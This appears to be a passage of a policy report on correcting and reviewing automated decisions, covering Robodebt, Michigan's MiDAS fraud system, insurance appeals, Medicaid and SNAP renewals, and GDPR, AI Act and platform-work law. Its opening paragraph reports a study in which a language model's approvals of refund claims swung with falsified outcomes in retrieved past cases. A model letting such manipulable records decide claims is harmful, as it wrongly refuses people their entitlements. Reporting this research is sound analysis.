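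Errors also spread through records. The banks that read the hypothetical driver's fraud flag never saw the evidence behind it, and a language model that consults past cases can also repeat their mistakes. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for refunds and similar claims, along with three past cases and their recorded outcomes. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the request all six times when the records showed that similar requests had failed. When the researchers changed only those outcomes, it approved the request all six times.

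Across 65 requests, reversing the recorded outcomes changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. A warning that the records might be wrong reduced the effect to about 22 points. The researchers chose close calls, where a model is easiest to sway, and found no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models they tested. But if a deployer uses a cheaper model, one wrong refusal could still become a precedent for many more.

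### Decisions that could have gone either way

Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, but the problem may affect only some people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which prisoners in Catalonia would return to prison, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random made the same prediction about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people.

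For the other 30%, or roughly 560 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison service chose. Most were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, which resolves doubt in the prisoner's favour but misses more people who will reoffend. Earlier studies often found more disagreement between models. The Catalan models may have been more alike because they had to meet rules about fairness and about how each factor could affect the score.

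A language model can make arbitrary decisions even if the deployer never changes it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had real complaints about US financial companies rewritten in different styles, with instructions to preserve the facts. Three systems then decided what the customer should receive. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The systems responded far more strongly to changes in the facts than to changes in style, so most decisions were not arbitrary. But a customer who lost because of how the complaint was worded would have no way of knowing it.

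Human judgment can reduce the effect of some of this arbitrariness. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and admissions officers saw a score from one or the other at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, because the officers read the whole application and used the score only as a rough guide. If software had admitted everyone above a fixed score, the choice of model would have determined whether some applicants got in.

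Running the same model again is a poor test for arbitrariness because it will usually give the same answer. A deployer learns more by running several good models and checking which people get different results. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which drew on 1,500 medical models, found that groups of models gave more accurate and less arbitrary predictions when they could abstain.

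### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far one error can spread without any machine learning. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) and other accounts record that the government used it from July 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period.

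Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six months. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have failed to report A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. Checking the arithmetic in her case would not reveal the error, which could affect anyone with irregular work.

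The Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

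Victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers raised concerns about the fault, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. A federal court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time, more than four years after it began.

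The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so people who had paid such debts were due refunds. Officials did not have to establish what each person had earned, because the unlawful method was reason enough to cancel the debt. A public inquiry delivered its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* in July 2023, with 57 recommendations.

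### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. It also searched claims dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. People the agency accused faced penalties, and some lost wages or tax refunds.

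The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, but this did not undo the earlier findings. Claimants sued the same year, and a local television station and Congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to act. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that by December 2016 the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of the fraud findings. The agency then extended the review to cases that had also involved staff.

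The agency published the final results in August 2017, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. Nobody had appealed any of these findings, and appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

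The claimants' lawsuit took much longer. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The approval came more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases. About 3,000 people share the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

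Many of the errors had a common cause. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had worked on. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that the person was working while claiming benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme used much the same method. In another 7.5%, or about 515 cases, relevant information had arrived after the decision and was already on file, so someone only had to look at the case again.

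A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency maintained that in most cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer could supply weekly wages, so it may have cleared some people who had committed fraud. The 93% and 85% figures therefore measure how often the agency could not support its accusation of fraud, which is still serious because the penalty depends on intent.

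### The case for software

Human decisions can be at least as unreliable. Across 36,464 submissions to the conference that Guo studied, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others. In the hiring study, how strongly recruiters tended to favour an applicant had almost no relationship to whether that applicant got the job. Michigan's investigators were better than the computer alone, but the agency still reversed 44% of the findings in their cases.

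People also share errors when they follow the same instructions. Staff working by hand could have averaged incomes too, and Michigan's investigators worked on cases in which the agency did. Automation lets an agency apply such a policy to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone examines the first results.

The best argument for software is that a deployer can re-run it. Bone and colleagues' experiment required 121,600 decisions from each model, and the final run took about 24 hours of computing time on a single chip. No human office could reconsider that many applications in a day, or ask last year's caseworkers to judge the same files without remembering them. Human reviewers may not know what happened the first time. When Virgin Money reconsidered the landlord's bank statement, it had no record of its original check.

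Re-running software has limits. If a provider has withdrawn the model, the deployer can't reproduce the original decision. If the file contains only a quarterly wage, no model can recover the weekly figures, and Michigan's agency often struggled to get them from employers. If the deployer re-runs the same faulty rule on the same data, it will repeat its mistakes.

### What automation changes

Software errors are distributed differently from human errors, though the evidence doesn't show that software is wrong more often than people in general. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions and expects 5% of them to be wrong. If its caseworkers make mistakes independently, it will usually have between 36 and 64 errors, and finding one won't help much in finding the rest. If one rule decides every case, and there is a 5% chance that the rule is wrong for everyone, the expected number of errors is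 still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

The second office's worst possible outcome is much worse, but its errors are easier to correct. Checking a handful of cases thoroughly would probably expose the faulty rule, and a search of the records would find everyone it affected. Real systems fall between these extremes, since a fault may affect only people with irregular wages or a certain type of payslip. Still, one successful complaint about an automated decision is often evidence about many other decisions, and the deployer should look for those cases instead of waiting for each person to complain.

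The case for later review is stronger for automated decisions than for human ones, because each investigation can correct more errors. This advantage depends on records of the data, the model version and the reason for each decision. Without them, a deployer that has made the same mistake thousands of times may have to correct it one file at a time.

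## Who starts a review and who does the work

Michigan's unemployment agency started its own review of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and asked employers for the missing weekly wages. If it had instead written to everyone it had accused and asked for their old payslips, the review would still have been automatic, but people who had moved or thrown their payslips away might not have benefited.

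Who has to start a review is therefore a separate question from who has to supply the evidence and do the work. The answers to these two questions give four combinations.

| | The person does most of the work | The deployer does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| The person starts it | Someone with an old conviction finds out whether they can have it cleared, gathers the papers and files a petition | A cardholder reports a wrong charge, and the card company has to investigate |
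| The deployer starts it | A benefits office sets a renewal date, and the recipient must send in forms and payslips and attend an interview | A state checks wage records it already has and renews someone's health insurance without contacting them |

The driver whose account the platform closed is in the first position. She has to discover the fraud flag, find the camera footage and write the complaint. If she were in the last position, the platform would rescore her old data, check whether its new delivery codes had removed the risk, and ask her only for information it could not find on its own.

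### The right to contest a decision

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a legal right to challenge significant decisions that software makes or helps to make, including decisions by private companies. Most American proposals at the time dealt with whole systems, for example by requiring companies to audit them. Kaminski and Urban also wanted an individual right, because the chance to challenge a decision with serious effects is a basic principle of the rule of law.

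They classify such rights along two axes. One runs from precise rules, such as a duty to answer within 14 days, to looser standards, such as a duty to give a fair hearing. The other runs from procedural rights, which entitle a person to a process, to substantive rights, which entitle a person to a particular result. A driver with a purely procedural right would get an answer to her complaint. A substantive right might also let her insist that the platform reopen her account if it had no evidence of theft.

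Kaminski and Urban acknowledge that a right to contest depends on other protections, because without notice and some explanation of the decision, a person may have nothing to argue against. The official who hears the challenge may also trust the software too much, and nobody yet knew how far challenges would reduce the savings from automation.

The right is valuable because the person often knows something the deployer does not. But it helps only those who use it, and some people cannot, as *M.H. v. the United Kingdom* showed.

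### How few people appeal

American health insurers have to report how often people appeal, which provides a large test of review on request. KFF, a health policy research group, analysed the 2024 figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers pay for many treatments only if they have approved them in advance. Marketplace plans are private policies that people buy for themselves, and the figures for them cover bills that arrive after treatment.

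| | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans on HealthCare.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4.1 million | About 85 million |
| Share that people appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals in which the insurer changed its decision | 80.7% | About 34% |

The Medicare Advantage figures include partial refusals and partial reversals, such as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The marketplace figures cover only providers in the insurer's network. Insurers use software for some of these decisions and staff for others.

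A refused bill doesn't always need an appeal, because the clinic can sometimes send a new bill, which the insurer may pay while the original still counts as refused. But many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that only 40% of consumers believed they could take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure. Among insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, only one in ten filed a formal appeal.

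People also tend to give up after one attempt. When marketplace insurers rejected appeals, patients took only about 4% of those cases to an independent reviewer.

### The refusals nobody appealed

People appealed only about 470,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals, and insurers changed about 380,000 of those, or about four in five. That rate may not hold for all refusals, because nobody knows what insurers would have done with the other 3.6 million. The overall share could be anywhere from about 9%, if they would have changed none of those, to about 98%, if they would have changed them all.

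People who appeal an insurer's refusal may have unusually strong cases, perhaps because a doctor has offered to write a letter. The refusals that nobody appeals would then be less likely to be mistakes. But people may also fail to appeal because they are too ill or don't understand the notice, and neither reason makes the insurer's decision more likely to be right. Lenders have a similar selection problem with the applicants they refuse.

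Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires advance approval for far fewer services than Medicare Advantage does. Its figures for 2022 fit the idea that people appeal their strongest cases. For certain medical equipment, 1.5% of refusals led to an appeal, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, 19.6% of refusals led to an appeal, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, KFF found that Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51.0%). Because the relationship between the two rates varies, no simple adjustment will turn the success rate among appeals into an error rate for all refusals.

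A successful appeal may not mean that the insurer made a mistake. The doctor may have left a document out of the first request and sent it with the appeal. The patient still waited longer for treatment, but the remedy might be to improve the request form rather than the decision rule.

An insurer could get a much better estimate of how many unappealed refusals are wrong by choosing 1,000 at random and investigating them thoroughly, which includes obtaining any missing documents. The estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Michigan's agency in effect did this for every unappealed finding, and most of its accusations were not upheld. A lack of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are right, though Michigan's results don't show that most insurance refusals are wrong.

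### Clearing old convictions

An old conviction can keep affecting someone's chances of a job or a home, so people with one have a stronger reason to ask for a review than a patient with a single disputed bill. Many American states allow expungement, which removes a conviction from the public record. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2021) studied how this worked in Michigan when people had to petition for it. The study used anonymised criminal records and employment information from the state, including data on everyone who had received an expungement by March 2014.

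In a 2020 article in the magazine Regulation about their study, the researchers reported that only 6.5% of eligible people received an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. The other 93.5% includes both people who never applied and people whose petitions failed.

Several states have since passed laws to clear some records automatically. Prescott and Starr list Pennsylvania in 2018, Utah, California and New Jersey in 2019, and Michigan in 2020. Expungement usually depends on conditions that a state can check in its own records, such as the type of crime, the number of convictions and a waiting period of up to 20 years. A search may miss people whose sentences have no completion date on file. But even a search that found only 80% of the people who qualified would clear the records of 800 out of every 1,000, compared with 65 under Michigan's petition system.

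Automatic clearing is harder when a condition depends on facts that are not in the database. If a law required a person to have reformed, an official would need to know about their work, family or treatment, and the person would have to supply some of that information. The state could still start the process by writing to everyone who met the other conditions.

### Reviews that come with a form

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, reviews its members automatically. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress gave states extra money to keep nearly everyone enrolled, and membership of Medicaid and the related children's programme rose from 71 million to 94 million. In April 2023 states began removing people again.

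A state must first try to renew someone's coverage using information it already has, such as income data from the food benefits programme. If that is enough, it renews the coverage without asking the person for anything. Otherwise it requests more information, and if the person does not reply in time, it ends their coverage. Officials call this a procedural disenrolment, and it can happen to people who still qualify.

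GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the outcomes of 89 million reviews completed up to September 2024. States renewed coverage in about 62 million cases, more than 60% of which required nothing from the person. They ended coverage in 26.8 million cases, almost 19 million of them (about 70%) for procedural reasons.

Some of those 19 million removals involved people who had found better-paid work or other insurance and ignored the form because they no longer needed the coverage. The data don't show how many still qualified. About 14% of people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were back in the programmes by March 2024, but others who qualified may never have returned. A high procedural share also doesn't necessarily mean that a state removed many people. North Carolina ended coverage in only 13% of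 reviews, although 85% of those removals were procedural.

States that did more of the Medicaid renewal work themselves tended to remove fewer people. In five of the six states with the lowest removal rates, more than 65% of renewals were automatic. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) reports that at least 90% of North Carolina's renewals were automatic, compared with at most 11% in Texas, which ended coverage in more than half of its reviews. These comparisons don't prove that automatic renewals caused the difference, because states also had different income limits, and Maine, which had the lowest removal rate, had stopped procedural removals for a year.

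Help with the forms may matter too. Among people who received care in their homes or communities, 3% lost full coverage between April and December 2023, compared with 18% of members generally. Officials told GAO that these people are more likely to have someone to help them with renewal forms, and that they often qualify because of a disability, which changes less than income does.

Stopping the reviews also has drawbacks. Tolbert and Corallo note that continuous coverage raises public spending and keeps some people enrolled after they stop qualifying.

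### Losing food benefits because of an interview date

A study of food benefits in San Francisco provides better evidence that paperwork itself removes people who still qualify. Recipients of SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food, had to recertify, usually once a year, by submitting an application, documenting their income and completing an interview with a caseworker. The caseworker used the interview to help recipients through the process, not to decide whether they qualified.

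The office gave each person an interview date in the month their benefits were due to end. Anyone who missed it could reschedule, but everyone had to finish by the last day of the month. Someone with an interview on the 2nd therefore had almost four weeks to fix any problems, while someone with an interview on the 28th had only a few days. Caseworkers assigned the dates effectively at random.

Homonoff and Somerville's *Program Recertification Costs* (2020) used differences in interview dates to test whether recertification removed only people who no longer qualified. If it did, the interview date would not affect who kept their benefits. Of the 39,360 recertifications studied between November 2014 and November 2016, 48% succeeded. Each day's delay in the interview date reduced the chance of success by about 0.38 percentage points. People with the latest dates were about 10.6 percentage points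 less likely to keep their benefits than people with the earliest, a drop equal to 22% of the average success rate.

People with later interview dates were no more likely to miss their first interview, but they had less time to reschedule. The researchers suggest that many people had forgotten the appointment or never known about it, and they found some evidence that early voicemails and text messages helped. People with earlier interviews also received their paperwork two or three days sooner, but accounting for this changed the result only slightly.

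People who lost their benefits because of a late date missed out on an average of $550 over the next year. About three-quarters returned to the programme within weeks, but a quarter stayed off for at least a year and lost up to about $2,000 each. The *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) associates losing food benefits with more hunger and worse health, and finds that young adults, people with jobs and households with children are especially likely to drop out and return.

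Homonoff and Somerville found that people who lost their food benefits because of a late interview had been receiving about as much as the average recipient, so they seem to have been just as needy. They found no sign that paperwork filters out people who need a benefit less, which is how economists sometimes defend it.

The result covers one part of the process in one city, where households were smaller than the national average. But the review was automatic and on time, and it still removed people for reasons unrelated to whether they qualified.

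### When a review needs evidence of improvement

A review can also go wrong because the new reviewer disagrees with the old one. US disability law guards against this. The Social Security Administration regularly checks whether recipients are still disabled. Under a 1984 amendment to the Social Security Act, it can generally stop benefits only if substantial evidence shows that the person's condition has improved in a way that affects their ability to work, and that they can now do substantial paid work.

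Suppose an official awarded benefits in 2022 to a warehouse worker with a damaged spine, and in 2026 another official thinks the award was generous. If the scans and the doctor's notes show the same injury and pain as in 2022, the agency normally has to keep paying. Exceptions include cases where the worker obtained the award by fraud or the evidence shows that the original decision was wrong. The agency must also weigh the evidence neutrally, without presuming that someone is still disabled because an earlier official said so.

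The agency starts these reviews and shares the work with recipients. It can request records from doctors and pay for a medical examination, but recipients must answer its questions and attend the examination. If they refuse to cooperate without a good reason, the agency can stop their benefits.

Requiring evidence of change protects someone who has a benefit, but it would work against a banned driver who had been honest all along. Reviewers should therefore begin by asking what has changed when they review a benefit, and when they review a ban they also have to ask whether it was ever justified.

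### Medicaid reviews twice a year

A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires states to check every six months, instead of every twelve, whether most adults who qualify through the expansion of Medicaid still qualify. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the programme, explained the change to states in *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations”* (2026). The new schedule applies to renewals scheduled on or after 1 January 2027. Certain American Indians and Alaska Natives are exempt, and people in other groups stay on their existing schedules.

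The law left the division of work unchanged. States must still check their own data first. If they need more information, they must send a form prefilled with what they have and allow at least 30 days for a reply. Before removing anyone, a state must consider whether the person qualifies on another ground, give at least 10 days' notice and offer a hearing.

In one of the agency's examples, a man called David has Medicaid coverage from June to November 2027. His state begins each renewal about 90 days before coverage ends, so this one starts on 1 September. David will have a renewal under way for about half of his time on Medicaid.

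How much harm more frequent reviews do depends on how many people the state can renew without their help. Suppose 10% of eligible people who receive a form fail to return it in time. If a state sends everyone a form once a year, 10% of eligible people lose their coverage. If it sends everyone a form twice a year, 19% lose coverage at least once. But if it can renew 60% of people from its own data each time and sends forms to the rest, 4% lose coverage at each renewal, or about 8% over the year, which is less than the 10% who lose it when everyone gets one form a year.

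Another part of the law makes that harder. Many of the same adults must also show that they work or volunteer 80 hours a month, or are in school at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). A state may find a job in its wage records, but it is less likely to have a record of volunteering at a food bank.

In November 2026 CMS offered states extra time to improve their systems for the Medicaid work requirement. Landi's *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (2026) reports that, until the end of June 2027, states that accept may avoid removing people for failing to meet the requirement. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that these states must still check who meets it. The delay applies only to the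 work requirement, so someone who ignores an ordinary renewal form could still lose coverage.

States have had little time to prepare for the renewals. They needed federal guidance to change their computer systems and plan for the extra work, but the guidance was due by the end of 2025 and appeared on 6 March 2026, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Releases Guidance on 6-Month Medicaid Renewals for Expansion Adults* (2026).

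### Why the deployer should do most of the work

Review on request misses people who don't know about a decision, don't know their rights or can't face the process. Automatic review reaches them, but it can fail for the same reasons if it depends on their returning a form. For a continuing decision with serious effects, the better default is for the deployer to start the review and do most of the work. It knows when it made the decision and what data it used, and it can check thousands of cases with one search.

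The deployer should not do all of the work. Halifax reconsidered Miss W's fraud marker partly because she explained that an acquaintance had pressured her, which no search of the bank's records would have revealed. A deployer can do what it can alone and then ask a specific question, such as "Did anyone else have access to your account in May?" This is much easier to answer than an invitation to submit any relevant evidence. People also need to be able to request a review before the scheduled date, so Kaminski and Urban's right remains useful alongside automatic review.

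The deployer must also decide what to do if the person does not reply. If a banned driver does not answer, the platform can still complete the review with the evidence it has and lift the ban if that evidence no longer supports it. A benefits agency has a harder choice, because someone who does not answer may have moved away or died. It can try other ways to reach the person before stopping payments, and make the payments easy to restore. Montana, for example, has a 90-day reconsideration period after a procedural removal from Medicaid.

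### Cost

Reviewing every decision can be expensive. Spending half an hour on each of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed would take 1.8 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 full-time reviewers. Insurers would pass at least some of that cost on to their members or the government.

Most reviews can start without a person reading a file. A state can search for old convictions that meet its conditions, and an insurer can begin with a random sample of refusals to find out which kinds are most often wrong. Investigating 1,000 cases at half an hour each would take 500 hours.

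Making the person do the work also shifts the burden to them without removing it. They have to find documents and may lose a day's pay to attend an interview, none of which appears in the agency's budget. The agency still bears some of the cost. Homonoff and Somerville cite earlier research finding that cases that dropped out of the food programme and came back cost up to twice as much to administer as cases that recertified successfully.

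### Intrusion

A deployer that does more of the review work itself may need to know more about people. A benefits agency that renews payments automatically might want continuous access to wages, bank balances and addresses, but some recipients would rather send in a payslip once a year. A platform checking whether a banned driver has since been honest might ask other courier companies about her, and so reveal the accusation to them.

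This objection is a good reason to limit what a deployer may collect. The deployer can start with the data behind the original decision and records it already has a right to use. If it needs more sensitive data, it can let the person choose whether to supply the data themselves or allow the deployer to obtain it.

There should also be limits on what the agency can do with the data, because old or incomplete data may be good enough to continue a benefit but not to end it. In Medicaid, a state can renew coverage from its own records alone, but when those records are not enough, it has to ask the person for information before it can remove them. The Robodebt scheme and Michigan's agency used averaged wages as grounds for accusing people, which is much more dangerous.

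### Reviews that make things worse

People can choose whether to draw attention to their case by appealing, but a compulsory review takes that choice away. Someone receiving a disability benefit may dread a review letter even if their condition has not changed, because a mistake could cost them their income. Guaranteeing more frequent reviews would hardly help people in this position.

This is much less of a problem when the deployer reviews a burden. The driver has already lost her account, so the review will usually either restore it or change nothing. She might still be worse off if the reviewer found an old complaint and extended the fraud flag by another six years. The platform can prevent this with a rule that a scheduled review may reduce or end a measure but never add to it. If the reviewer finds evidence of a different fraud, the platform can open a separate case, tell the driver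 what it suspects and let her answer before it decides.

A similar rule would not work for benefits, because an agency that could never reduce a payment at a review would have to keep paying people who had become ineligible. The disability standard is a reasonable compromise because it lets the agency stop paying someone who has recovered, but generally not someone whose new reviewer merely takes a stricter view of the same injury.

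## What current law requires for automated decisions

Most laws on automated decisions let people ask for a review, and some require deployers to check their systems periodically. As of December 2026, the main European and North American laws do not guarantee that individual decisions will be re-examined. EU rules on platform work come close, and an older American rule on credit cards requires re-examination for one type of decision.

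### The GDPR and the fine on Uber

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 sets no deadline for contesting a decision, so a driver in the EU could still contest a platform's automated closure of her account two years later. The platform has no duty under Article 22 to review the closure unless she asks.

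Article 22 doesn't apply to decisions with real human involvement, so human review before a decision removes the Article 22 right to contest it later. If an employee properly considers a driver's case before closing her account, the driver has no right under Article 22 to contest the closure, even if the employee's reasons are out of date a year later.

The Dutch fine on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers concerned this first stage. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the regulator also found Uber had failed to tell drivers properly when software made these decisions. The regulator made its decision on 17 August 2026, and the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

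Uber suspended some drivers because its systems classified them as having taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips without intending to complete them. The company said these suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent deactivations. The regulator disputed the claim about permanent deactivations for drivers with low ratings. In a report carried by Euronext, Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and the other years covered by the case.

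A fine does not by itself restore a driver's account. Unless Uber reviews its old cases, a driver it wrongly deactivated in 2019 would have to ask for reinstatement or claim compensation.

The GDPR's general rules on personal data give people with fraud flags more protection. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if no one complains. It may not keep data longer than it needs, and the law's introductory text recommends time limits for erasing data or periodically reviewing it. If a platform in the EU corrects or erases a driver's flag, it must tell each organisation that received the flag, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

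These duties apply to data, so fulfilling them may not change the decision. If the driver is innocent, an entry that reads "fraud" is inaccurate, but one that reads "our model gave this driver a score of 0.83 in March 2024" is still accurate. The platform could also erase the flag and leave her account closed.

### Britain's replacement rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds for using personal data, without needing a contract or consent. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene.

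The change matters most before a decision is made. Afterwards, a British driver is in much the same position as one in the EU, because she has to start the challenge herself. But the Act lets a minister add safeguards by regulation, so the government could require scheduled reviews of automated account bans without passing another Act.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its rules for "high-risk" uses cover software that helps hire, monitor or dismiss workers, assess people's credit, or decide who receives public benefits. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest.

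Under the high-risk rules, a system's developer must design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. If the developer has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and inform deployers. Deployers must monitor the system and stop using it if it may present a serious risk. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

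Suppose a benefits agency's system misreads a certain type of payslip, and the developer discovers the fault in March. The developer has to correct it and tell the agency, which protects people who apply in April. The Act does not require the agency to reopen the claims it refused in January, though they would be easiest to find now, when the agency knows what went wrong and whom it probably affected. Evidence could also be lost if the agency waits, because the Act only requires the system's logs to be kept for six months.

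### Two-yearly evaluations of platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has the most detailed rules for cases like the driver's. It covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and they may protect workers further.

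Under the Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so software could not close the driver's account overnight. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and a contact person to discuss them with.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, the impact of individual decisions that automated systems make or support. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation and receive the results, which workers can also ask to see. The staff responsible must have the authority to override automated decisions and are protected from dismissal for using it.

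An evaluation of this kind could easily uncover wrongful suspensions. Suppose a platform suspends 300 drivers for suspected detours over two years, then finds that its map did not show a closed bridge. If these suspensions infringed the drivers' rights, Article 10 requires the platform to take steps "to avoid such decisions in the future". It would have to correct the map or stop using the detour check. Article 10 does not require it to lift the 300 suspensions, even though its staff have the power to do so.

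Under Article 11, a worker or their representative can request a review of a past decision, and the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. The paragraph on rectification does not mention a request for review.

There is a good argument that the platform must therefore lift the 300 suspensions even if the drivers have not complained. The duty to rectify depends on whether a decision infringes someone's rights, and after the evaluation the platform knows that these decisions do. The deadline for rectification also runs from the decision, not from a complaint. The argument against this duty is that Article 11 is headed "Human review", and the Directive's introductory text discusses rectification straight after the right to request a review.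 Article 10 also has its own remedy, and the legislators could have included past decisions in it.

The deadline causes problems on either reading. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, it can reply as late as 24 March. But it had to rectify the suspension within two weeks of making it, by 15 March. An evaluation two years later would come long after the deadline. National legislators could solve the problem by counting the two weeks from the day the platform discovers the infringement, and by stating that an evaluation can trigger the duty to rectify.

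Even the generous reading does not guarantee re-examination. The platform can evaluate the impact of its decisions with statistics or a sample, so nobody may ever look at a particular driver's file. A suspension can also be mistaken, or no longer necessary, without infringing any right. Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation, which has its own complaints procedure. These could include a freelance plumber who finds customers through an app.

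The Directive also limits the evidence available for a later review. Platforms may not use automated systems to collect data about workers who are not offering or performing platform work. A platform reviewing a long ban would therefore have to rely mainly on its old records, changes in its own procedures and whatever the driver chose to send.

### Colorado's new law

In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI in important decisions. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to review each high-risk system every year, but legislators replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law focuses instead on transparency about adverse outcomes, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

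Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the old law in court. The company and the state's attorney general jointly asked for a stay of enforcement, which a federal court granted on 27 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and public benefits. If an automated output contributes materially to a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data, though not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

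The driver in the invented case would probably get none of this in Colorado. The law covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out independent contractors. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. Even without those exclusions, the law would not apply to a decision made in 2024 that was still in force in 2027.

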